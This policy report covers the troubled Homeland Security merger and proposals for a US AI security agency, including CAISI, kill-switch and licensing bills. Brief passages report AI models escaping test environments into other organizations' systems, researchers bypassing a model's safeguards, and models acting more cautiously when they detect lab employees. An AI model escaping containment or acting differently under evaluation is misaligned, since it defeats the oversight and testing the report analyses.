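In January 2003, before most of the agencies had moved, GAO put the merger on its High-Risk List of government operations that are especially vulnerable to waste or failure, or that need an overhaul. GAO's *Major Management Challenges and Program Risks* (2003) gives three reasons: the merger was very large and complex, many of the agencies already had serious problems, and the country could suffer badly if the department failed. David Walker, who headed GAO, thought the merger could succeed, but said at a press conference, "We believe it is a challenge" (Nextgov, 2003).

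GAO wrote that successful transformations of large organizations can take five to seven years, even when the reorganization is easier and the pressure for quick results is lower than in this case. Seven years was therefore an optimistic estimate for this department. The Defense Department, which supporters of the merger often cited, still had management problems that went back to its own unfinished integration more than 50 years earlier, even though nearly all of its original agencies did the same kind of work.

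GAO also warned that productivity in private companies usually falls at first after a big merger. Managers spend their time on the merger instead of longer-term work, and employees worry about their jobs. GAO advised the department to set milestones for the full transition and assign a dedicated team to manage it. In May 2007, more than four years later, GAO reported that the department still lacked an integration strategy, a timeline and a dedicated team.

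### The personnel system

Bush risked the bill in the autumn of 2002 to get more freedom over pay, hiring and discipline. The Act gave the secretary and the head of the government's personnel office "broad authority" to write a new personnel system (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The system had to be "flexible" and "contemporary", but it also had to ensure that employees could bargain collectively.

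The department published its rules on 1 February 2005, 26 months after Bush signed the Act. They barred managers from negotiating over staffing levels, assignments, deployments or technology, or over the procedures for making most of those decisions. The department could also cancel any part of a signed contract that conflicted with a new directive. The secretary would appoint an internal board to settle disputes about what was open to negotiation.

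Under ordinary federal labor law, managers could decide, for example, to move some border inspectors from day shifts to night shifts, but the union could negotiate how managers chose them and how much notice they got. Under the new rules, the union could negotiate neither. It could ask for help with personal hardship, but only if the change had a significant effect and managers expected it to last more than 60 days. Even if the union won a contract clause on this, the department could override it.

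The unions sued, and in August 2005 Judge Rosemary Collyer blocked the labor rules. In June 2006, Judge Edwards wrote for an appeals court in *National Treasury Employees Union v. Chertoff* that a right to bargain means nothing if one side can cancel the contract. The court also held that the department had left the unions too little to bargain about, reversing Collyer on that point.

The government argued that the law called for flexibility and did not require the department to follow ordinary labor law. Edwards agreed with the second point but called the government's conclusion "specious". He noted that the law also required the system to be contemporary, and that the government could not name any contemporary system with such narrow bargaining. He left the new limits on employees' appeals against punishment for a later case.

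The department then dropped its appeal, according to AFGE. The appeals court's ruling did not concern pay, but the department never moved most of its workforce to the planned performance-based pay.

The unions won because the Homeland Security Act guaranteed bargaining. The TSA had been able to refuse to bargain with screeners because the 2001 Act gave them no such guarantee. The department probably could have had a milder system. Edwards did not require it to copy the ordinary labor statute, so it might have kept special emergency rules if it had left normal bargaining alone. Instead, the department got almost nothing it could use from a dispute that had held up the merger in the Senate for weeks.

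Less controversial work on personnel also went slowly. In 2003 the department began combining its agencies' computer systems for human resources. MeriTalk, citing GAO, reported that the department had still not finished after more than two decades and at least $262 million.

### The intelligence directorate

The administration had promised that one part of the new department would bring together everything the government knew about threats inside the country. On 28 January 2003, four days after Ridge took office, Bush weakened that plan by announcing a Terrorist Threat Integration Center under the director of central intelligence, who also ran the CIA. The center opened that May with analysts from the CIA, the FBI, the Pentagon and the new department. In December 2004 Congress put its successor, the National Counterterrorism Center, into law under a new director of national intelligence,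 who was also outside the department.

There was a good case for the center, because analysts on loan from the CIA and FBI could bring access to their own agencies' files, which the department lacked. But in June 2002 Ridge had dismissed the idea of leaving the analysis to a CIA center, and less than eight months later the administration chose something close to it.

That left the department's intelligence directorate with a much smaller job than the broad one the law had given it. The Council on Foreign Relations' guide *Department of Homeland Security* calls the directorate "notoriously error-prone" and notes that its list of critical infrastructure included mini-golf courses. The guide also blames it for putting members of Congress on the no-fly list, although the TSA, which was in a different directorate, managed that list.

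Chertoff's reorganization moved the analysts into a separate Office of Intelligence and Analysis. The office was still needed to pass warnings to states, cities and companies, which the CIA was badly placed to do within the United States. But a much smaller law could have created such an office.

The department also had yet to work out how to share information with the FBI. In 2023 GAO asked the two agencies to check whether their agreements on domestic terrorism adequately covered their joint work. Two years later they had reached one new agreement, which placed a single FBI employee in a department counterterrorism office, according to Currie's 2025 GAO testimony, *Department of Homeland Security*.

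### FEMA and Hurricane Katrina

FEMA had been an independent agency since Carter's presidency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Disaster Policy Nerds Explain the Good, Bad, and Ugly* dates its founding to 1979. The Bush administration moved it into the department partly to use its experience with states and cities.

The department then gave much of the work with states and cities to other offices. In March 2004 it combined two offices that helped state and local governments prepare into one that reported to the secretary. In July 2005 Chertoff announced that a new directorate would take over FEMA's remaining work on preparedness so that FEMA could concentrate on responding to disasters. The people who planned with a state before a disaster would then work in a different part of the department from those who helped it afterwards.

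Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana on 29 August 2005, 47 days after Chertoff's announcement. It killed more than a thousand people and flooded New Orleans for weeks. FEMA was slow to send help and often did not know what was happening in the city. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, critics said the merger led almost directly to FEMA's poor planning and slow response.

Chertoff's reorganization cannot have caused much of this, because it did not take effect until October. The critics have a better case against the changes of 2003 and 2004, which put a secretary between FEMA's director and the president and took work with the states away from the agency. But state and city officials also made serious mistakes, and FEMA's director, Michael Brown, had little experience with disasters before he joined the agency. FEMA had also been widely criticized for its slow response to Hurricane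 Andrew in 1992, when it was still independent and reported to the president. The merger probably made the Katrina response worse, but nobody can say by how much.

Congress responded with the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which Bush signed on 4 October 2006. It kept FEMA in the department but undid much of what the department had done to it:

- **Preparedness.** Most of this work went back to FEMA, including grants to states.
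- **Leadership.** The administrator had to have experience in emergency management, and became the president's main adviser on the subject.
- **Protection.** The secretary could no longer move FEMA's functions elsewhere or substantially reduce them without Congress.

Less than four years after merging the agencies, Congress had decided that one of them needed protection from its own department.

FEMA still had staffing problems after the law passed. Currie testified that it had about 35 per cent fewer people than it needed at the start of fiscal year 2022. When Hurricane Milton came in October 2024, only 9 per cent of FEMA's disaster workforce was available, because the rest were already working on other disasters. The merger also left disaster recovery spread across more than 30 federal bodies. GAO added federal disaster assistance to the High-Risk List in February 2025.

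### Three attempts to unify the accounts

Each agency brought its own system for recording its spending. Headquarters tried twice to build a single system that would let the secretary see where the money went and compare agencies. It then settled for a less ambitious plan.

| Program | Fiscal years | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| eMerge2 | 2004–2006 | One system for the department | Halted in December 2005 after about $52 million |
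| Transformation and Systems Consolidation | 2007–2011 | One system for the department | Canceled after GAO upheld a rival bidder's protest |
| Financial Systems Modernization | From 2014 | Separate systems for different agencies | Coast Guard has moved, FEMA and ICE have not |

The department could not document the $52 million it said it had spent on the first program. Officials expected to reuse some of the work, but GAO judged that key parts had limited value. The second program depended on a contract worth up to $450 million, which the department had awarded to the technology company CACI, as Defense Daily reported.

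The third approach gave up on a single system. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing after the hurricanes of 2017, the chairman declared that this approach had failed too, but the department continued with it. The Coast Guard began using its new system in December 2021, as part of a $510 million program, but missed its target of having it fully working a year later, according to GAO.

FEMA uses six separate systems for finance and purchasing, and plans to switch systems partway through a year. FedScoop's *DHS data-migration guidance falls short as modernization project nears* reported in May 2026 that GAO had found gaps in the department's instructions for moving old data, including those on how to clean up the data first and what to do after the switch. GAO warned of errors, delays and extra cost.

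The department's financial statements received a clean opinion from its outside auditor for 12 years in a row, from fiscal year 2013 to 2024. The department did not get a clean opinion on its internal controls, the checks that keep the figures reliable, in any of those years. An organization can get its year-end totals right if enough people find and correct errors by hand, but its managers may not have trustworthy figures during the year. The department aims to have two straight years of clean opinions on its controls by November 2029, almost 27 years after the merger.

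The department may not have needed one system, since headquarters can combine reports from several systems if the agencies use the same definitions and keep good records. If the department had accepted that in 2003, it might have spent its first decade fixing the agencies' records instead of trying to replace everything at once.

### The committees in Congress

Congress moved the agencies into the new department but kept most of its own committee structure. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission reported that the department's leaders appeared before 88 committees and subcommittees, the same number that Brookings had counted before the merger. Later counts passed 100. The Commission wanted each chamber to make one committee chiefly responsible for the department.

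In 2003 the House and Senate appropriations committees each created a single subcommittee for the department's budget. This was real progress, because before September 11 the money for this work had come through about 2,000 separate accounts. In 2005 the House made its temporary Homeland Security Committee permanent, while the Senate gave the subject to an existing committee and renamed it. But older committees kept jurisdiction over many of the department's agencies. In the Senate, for example, the Commerce Committee kept the TSA and the Coast Guard, and in both chambers the judiciary committees kept much of immigration.

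FEMA, for example, answers to more than one House committee. In September 2025 the House Transportation Committee approved a bill to overhaul the agency. In November 2026 FEMA's administrator testified about the agency's readiness before a subcommittee of the House Homeland Security Committee, at a hearing titled *Beyond the Storm*.

Department officials have to prepare for all these hearings and may get conflicting instructions from them. Few members of Congress have reason to weigh the department's duties against each other, since a committee that cares about fisheries will ask the Coast Guard about fisheries. This narrow focus is also the best argument for leaving the committees as they are, because a specialist committee can notice if security work crowds out an agency's older duties, as Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast feared it would.

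The paper also argued that a crisis makes it harder for committees to defend their authority. That was only partly true in 2002. The committees could not stop the agencies from moving, but they kept the right to oversee them. Only members of Congress could take that right away, and many of them would have lost influence by doing so.

### What improved

GAO's high-risk listing once covered the merger as a whole. GAO narrowed it in stages, and since 2023 it has covered only the department's information technology and financial management. According to FedScoop, GAO said the department had made "substantial progress" in other areas.

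The department also acts on criticism more often than the government as a whole. In November 2024, it had carried out 84 per cent of GAO's recommendations after four years, compared with 70 per cent across the government. The department has so many duties that it still had 459 recommendations open in March 2025.

The department has saved some money by pooling its agencies' purchases. In fiscal year 2023, about $18 billion of the $22.5 billion it spent on common goods and services went through coordinated purchasing, and it reported savings of $502 million, a little over 2 per cent of the total. These savings are useful but small compared with the cost of a merger that took decades.

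The merger moved some of the old boundaries between agencies without removing them. It put some of the people who needed to talk to each other under one secretary, but many others still worked outside the department. In 2008 GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring the departments of Justice, Homeland Security and the Treasury to develop a joint radio system. By February 2025 Congress had not passed such a requirement.

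### Proposals to take the department apart

In his second term, President Trump first called for abolishing FEMA. In January 2025 he set up a council to review it. Drafts of the council's report proposed cutting half of FEMA's staff, according to news accounts that the Congressional Research Service cites. The final version, which the council approved on 7 May 2026, recommended keeping the agency but reducing its staff and raising the threshold for federal aid. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported that many of the report's proposals would need Congress's approval.

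David Richardson, who led FEMA for part of 2025 and tried to shut it down, now says the administration has abandoned that goal (Hersher 2026, *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA*). In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Cameron Hamilton as administrator. The administration had fired him as acting head in May 2025, a day after he told Congress that FEMA should not be eliminated.

Hamilton took over a much smaller FEMA. Frank (2026) reports in *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress* that the agency's staff fell by 22 per cent between January 2025 and June 2026, to 20,300, and that GAO had warned of "critically low staffing levels". On 19 November Hamilton told the House subcommittee that FEMA needed reform but gave few details, according to *FEMA chief, US House members push for emergency management changes* (News From The States, 2026).

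The House Transportation Committee's bill would keep FEMA but take it out of the department (Recamara, 2026, *NAMIC urges Congress to pass FEMA reform bill amid mounting disaster backlog*). The committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat sponsored the bill. It had been waiting for a floor vote since September 2025, and in July 2026 its sponsors held a hearing to press for one (Davidson, 2026, *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill*). As of May 2026, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

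DiMolfetta (2026), in *A plan to dismantle DHS is moving from idea to legislation*, reports that Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would turn the department's main agencies into independent bodies. Breaking up the department would be another large reorganization, and the agencies would again have to divide staff, contracts and computer systems while doing their jobs.

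### Whether to judge the merger over decades

Defenders of the merger say that critics judged it too early. The Defense Department was still working on its own integration half a century after its creation, and GAO never expected this merger to be quick. On this view, the poor response to Katrina and the failed accounting systems were early problems of a merger that later produced clean audits and a narrower high-risk listing.

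This defense can excuse almost any result unless somebody says in advance what should have happened by when. GAO's figure of five to seven years gives a rough deadline. By 2010 the second attempt at a common accounting system was close to failure, and the personnel system was gone. Even if the department deserved twice as long because of its size, it would have been starting its third accounting program around the time that longer period ended.

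Critics also object to the merger's timing, and later progress does not resolve that objection. The country merged these agencies because it feared another attack would come soon. If mergers reduce effectiveness at first, the government accepted weaker performance in the years when it thought the danger was greatest. The TSA moved into the department in March 2003, while it was still installing baggage-screening machines and had thousands of screeners' background checks to finish. When Hurricane Katrina struck, FEMA had been in the department for two and a half years and already faced another reorganization.

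It is hard to establish how much harm this did. The TSA's backlog came from its rushed hiring and might have been just as large if the agency had stayed in the Transportation Department. The absence of another attack on the scale of September 11 does not prove either side right, because too many other defenses changed at the same time.

The two arguments are also compatible, because a merger can be worth having 20 years later and still have been badly timed. The border agencies had the best reasons to combine, and Congress could have started with them. It could have left FEMA independent and waited to move the TSA until it was fully organized, as the House Transportation Committee had asked in 2002.

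## What a United States AI security agency would start from

As of December 2026, the United States has no agency with legal power to test, restrict or halt dangerous AI systems. If an attack led Congress to create one, it would probably build on what already existed. Congress took much of the 2001 Act from existing bills and an unfinished rule, and it formed the Department of Homeland Security from existing agencies. For AI, it could draw on a small testing center, a White House task force, some voluntary promises by companies and several competing bills.

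### Incidents during tests

Several AI models entered outside organizations' computer systems in 2026. These incidents happened during developers' tests and were not attacks. In July, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and entered another AI company's systems while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had left test environments and gained access to other organizations, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). More disclosures followed in September, some involving government websites, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

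The incidents changed what Congress was willing to discuss. They also exposed a problem that any new agency would inherit. The models got out before anyone had released them, so a law that applies only when a company puts a model on sale would come too late in such cases.

### CAISI and its budget

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, for the government, but it can't stop a company from releasing one. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department, and was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden.

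CAISI has a good reputation. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* says its evaluations have been consistently rigorous "despite previous underinvestment" and that it has earned the trust of companies and officials. The Federation is arguing for a better-funded national center, so it has a reason to praise the existing one.

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. On 25 June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and change the name to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which keeps the initials.

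The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called $20 million "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet say how much CAISI would need. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, also wanted more than $20 million but feared that the wrong figure could hurt the bill's chances later. Obernolte offered another amendment to remove the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI can hire, but withdrew that too, saying the right number wasn't clear.

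To illustrate the dispute with invented numbers, suppose a technical expert costs $400,000 a year, including equipment and overhead. Then $10 million pays for 25 experts, $20 million for 50 and $100 million for 250. With 25 experts, CAISI could assign about four to each of six large developers, with no money left for computing power. Even the $100 million would only be authorized, and Congress would still have to appropriate it.

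Obernolte had proposed the larger sum before. In early June he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of a broader AI law. According to her office's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, the draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, let it collect fees from large developers, and allowed it to pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. Congress gave the TSA similar freedom to set pay in 2001. The draft would also have made CAISI the lead administrator of the whole safety regime, according to her office's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). State attorneys general would have shared enforcement with the federal government, so that the law could still be enforced if the federal government failed to do so.

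### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the order as the start of an "era of super intelligence". The same day, AI executives signed an accord on the safety of frontier models. Earlier that month Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise the administration for preferring to work with AI companies over regulating them.

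The White House announced its Super Intelligence Force within a week. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force had held its first meeting by mid-October. It commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and told Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, to set up a way to report incidents to the government (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

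Like the Office of Homeland Security in 2001, the Force coordinates agencies that mostly report to someone else. Clayton also oversees the intelligence agencies, whereas Ridge had no other job. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote to Clayton and the president's science adviser asking for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber defense, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

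### The accord's deadlines

Six companies signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord contained four commitments but no dates. The companies and the Force did not agree on dates until early December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

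The White House published these dates on 3 December, which left the companies four weeks to find an auditor. There is no deadline for the auditor to finish any work, so a company could meet every December deadline before anyone outside it has examined a model. The 2001 Act's deadline for federal screeners left a similar gap.

The accord is also voluntary, so a company that misses a date breaks a promise to the president but not a law. The promise may still matter, because the companies want government contracts and goodwill, and in June the administration had shown that it could act against one of them without a new law.

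### The export controls of June

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to have federal agencies assess their models for national security risks. The order said it did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, points out. Ten days later the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

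Anthropic said the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the safeguards bypassed, the model could find software weaknesses and show how to exploit them. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the department used an "is-informed" letter. With such a letter, the department can tell a particular company that it needs a license to export a particular item, without first writing a general rule.

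The controls covered only foreign nationals. But Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", Roll Call reports, so it suspended the models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later in June, and Anthropic restored access.

So the government could already take a frontier model away from its users within days, even though no law directly gave it that power. The effect was much broader than the restriction itself because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality. If it had been able to, Americans could have kept using a model whose safeguards didn't hold. Export controls would also do little about a model that escapes while American staff are testing it on American servers.

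The Center for American Progress calls the controls a stark contradiction of the June order. It argues that the administration's steps since April, when Anthropic announced Mythos's hacking abilities, amount to a de facto licensing system. This is persuasive as a description of policy, but the legal contradiction is weaker, because the order only disclaimed authority for itself and the Commerce Department was using its separate powers over exports. Companies also got less from this arrangement than they would from a real licensing system, under which they would at least know in advance what they had to prove.

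### A kill switch at Homeland Security

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, shortly after the OpenAI incident. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. After consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, the secretary of homeland security could order a company to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

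A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for lacking a working shutdown switch, and up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order. The larger daily fine is twice what Congress gave CAISI for all of 2026. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

The bill is narrow, which makes it easier to explain and perhaps to pass. In October Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

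But the government needs to know that a model is dangerous before it can order a shutdown, and the government's testers work in the Commerce Department. The homeland security secretary would need either a second group of testers or another department's help. A switch also cannot stop copies that the developer does not control. If a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone who has downloaded them can keep running it.

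### The FRONTIER Act

Three other bills would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the AI newsletter Transformer.

The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out that version in detail. It covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning individual steps of arithmetic, and gives companies more duties as they get bigger:

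- **All frontier developers** would publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks, and report serious safety incidents.
- **Large developers**, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, would also publish a safety framework, follow it, and have an outsider audit their compliance every year.
- **Very large developers**, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private firm licensed by the government, to assess their safety continuously.

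The top tier requires high revenue as well as high spending. A startup that had spent $12 billion on AI but earned only $1 billion would not need a verifier, however capable its model was.

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules and license the verifiers. The secretary of commerce would appoint this officer, whereas the first head of the TSA needed the Senate's consent.

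A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce. "Catastrophic" means a single incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. If a final order directly followed a provisional one, a model could be suspended or restricted for 135 days before the secretary had to make a new finding to renew the order.

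The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Each violation of an order could cost up to $10 million per day, and a willful violation would be a crime. The TSA's emergency rules, by contrast, had no expiry date.

Developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, much as airlines once hired their own screening companies. The drafters seem to have seen the danger, because the bill would require GAO to report every year on whether the verifiers are independent of the AI industry.

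Another clause would make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to the secretary of homeland security. If Congress passed both bills in their July form, two departments could end up in court over which of them was allowed to act.

The July bill, H.R. 9925, had three sponsors from each party. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending. Trahan has since produced a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. It still sets no binding federal safety standards, and Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three.

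### The MONITOR and SAFE AI bills

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a true licensing system, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organizations to do the testing.

The FRONTIER Act lets a company release its model unless the government finds an imminent danger in time, while the MONITOR Act makes the company wait for a license, even if the regulator is slow or unsure. A short-staffed agency would therefore let dangerous models through under the FRONTIER Act and hold up safe ones under the MONITOR Act.

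The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats from California and Virginia, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Jacobs argues in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that "no industry gets to police itself". Under the bill, government evaluators would work inside the AI companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the secretary of commerce could block one that seemed too dangerous.

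The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. A company whose model broke into someone else's systems during a test might have to pay for the damage.

CAISI's most unusual power would be to limit the speed of AI development. It could require a company to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model, which might include computing power. It could also require meaningful human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their own successors. CAISI, which has a budget of $10 million, would be setting these limits for some of the richest companies in the world.

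The secretary's power to issue emergency orders would start almost at once, but most of the other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. Hashim considers this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. But an agency would need some of that time to hire and train its evaluators, and the TSA's first year showed that skipping that stage can cause problems.

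### A testing program at the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chose a third option, the Energy Department. Their bill, S. 2938, would have the department start a testing program within 90 days of the bill becoming law, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Some of the tests would be classified, and the department has experience with secret technical work because it runs nuclear weapons laboratories.

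The program would look for signs that a model could escape control, help foreign adversaries build weapons, threaten critical infrastructure or scheme against its users. The department would then use the results to write a plan for permanent oversight and send it to Congress. Under the text on Congress.wiki, the department would recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. Congress would therefore have test results before it designed the permanent regulator.

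| Bill | Department | Main power | Lead sponsors | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Order a slowdown or shutdown | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Introduced in July |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce | Temporary emergency orders | Trahan (D), with Obernolte (R) on the July version | July version in committee, revised version published |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce | License needed before release | Schiff (D) | Introduced on 3 December |
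| SAFE AI Act | Commerce | Safety standards, government testing, limits on pace | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | Discussion draft |
| S. 2938 | Energy | Testing, then a plan for regulation | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Introduced, sponsors asked for a vote in September |

### The prospects in Congress

None of these bills has become law, and those already introduced will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

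Support is bipartisan but limited. Seven of the 26 founders of a House caucus on AI safety, which started on 19 November, are Republicans. But in September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said Congress should "not smother American innovation". Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto any that passed. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) observes that the parties now cooperate on big laws mostly after a crisis.

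A dispute over state law could delay the creation of an AI security agency, as disputes over federal employees' status delayed the TSA and the Department of Homeland Security in 2001 and 2002. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from setting their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements for frontier models. It targeted laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. A Senate draft reported in September would have let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

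The three pending Commerce bills would leave stronger state laws in place. Jacobs calls hers "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Companies would then face federal rules plus different rules in each state that wanted stronger ones, which gives them a reason to push for a single national standard.

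## Setting up an AI security agency after an attack, step by step

Suppose criminals get around the safeguards on an American company's frontier model and use it to break into the computer systems of several hospitals. Patients die, and within a week leaders of both parties want a federal agency with legal power to test, restrict or halt such models.

No government has built an AI security agency after an attack, so the recommendations here are inferences from the American experience of 2001 to 2003, except where they come from a named writer. The best comparison for building a team is Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tested frontier models for the British government since 2023. But it grew without the pressure of an attack, and it has no power to stop a model's release.

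### How the work differs from airport screening

The TSA hired tens of thousands of people and could train each of them in about 100 hours. An AI security agency would need a few hundred people at most, but they would already have to know how to build or attack frontier models, and few people do. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, a 2026 job advertisement, describes the institute's technical team of just over 100 people as the largest team working on AI safety and security in any government.

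The TSA also had to reach more than 400 airports, while six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026. An agency could visit all six in its first week. But each company knows things about its own models that the agency can't learn elsewhere, which gives the company bargaining power. With so few companies, the agency also couldn't start with half of them and compare the two groups, as the TSA could have done with airports.

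Tests of AI models are also less settled than tests of airport screening. An airport tester knows there is a gun in the bag and can tell whether the screener missed it, but someone testing a model doesn't know in advance which dangerous abilities it has. If a test finds none, either the model lacks them or the test was too weak. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the British institute's view that lower-budget tests can underestimate what a model can do.

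Models may also act differently for different people. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that the nonprofit lab Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying the apparent user. The effects were small on average, but the models gave more cautious answers to people they took for AI lab employees. The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognized the person, but that of newer models no longer does.

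Finally, guns and explosives changed little while the TSA was installing its screening machines, but AI models change quickly. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and by mid-June the government was restricting two newer Anthropic models.

### Finding out what failed

In the autumn of 2001, Congress argued mostly about who should employ the airport screeners. The 9/11 Commission showed in 2004 that rules that allowed knives on board, the habit of cooperating with hijackers, and missed intelligence had mattered more, but by then the laws creating the TSA and the Department of Homeland Security were already in force. After an AI attack, Congress should ask a small technical team to report within about 30 days, and wait for the report before designing a permanent agency.

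For the hospital attack, the team would have to find out:

- whether the model gave the attackers anything they couldn't have got elsewhere
- whether a company's safeguards failed, or the attackers ran a copy that had none
- whether anyone had a warning and didn't pass it on
- whether up-to-date software would have protected the hospitals anyway

The remedy depends on how the attack happened. If the attackers ran a copy of the AI model they had downloaded, no order to a company would have stopped them. If the hospitals had left a known software flaw open for a year, money for repairs might save more lives than a new agency.

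There is a case for moving sooner, because public attention fades and recommendations can then go unused for years, as Senator Wyden complained in 2001. A 30-day inquiry could also be wrong, because the companies hold most of the records it would need. But the obvious repairs don't have to wait for the inquiry, just as airlines secured nearly all their cockpit doors in 2001 before the TSA existed.

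Congress is probably making a mistake if a bill's sponsors can describe the new agency's structure in detail but can't say which step of the attack the agency would have stopped.

### Choosing a host department

In October 2001 the Senate voted to put airport screeners under the Justice Department, which didn't want them. The Transportation Department was willing, and it could lend staff and rules to the TSA from the first day. Similarly, an AI security agency should start in a department that wants the work and already has some evaluators. That points to the Commerce Department, where CAISI already tests frontier models.

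Britain made a similar choice. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which the institute grew out of, was part of a science department with about 1,500 civil servants and followed its spending rules. Its chairman, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported to both the department's secretary of state and the prime minister. He could therefore rely on an existing administration and had a sponsor who could settle disputes.

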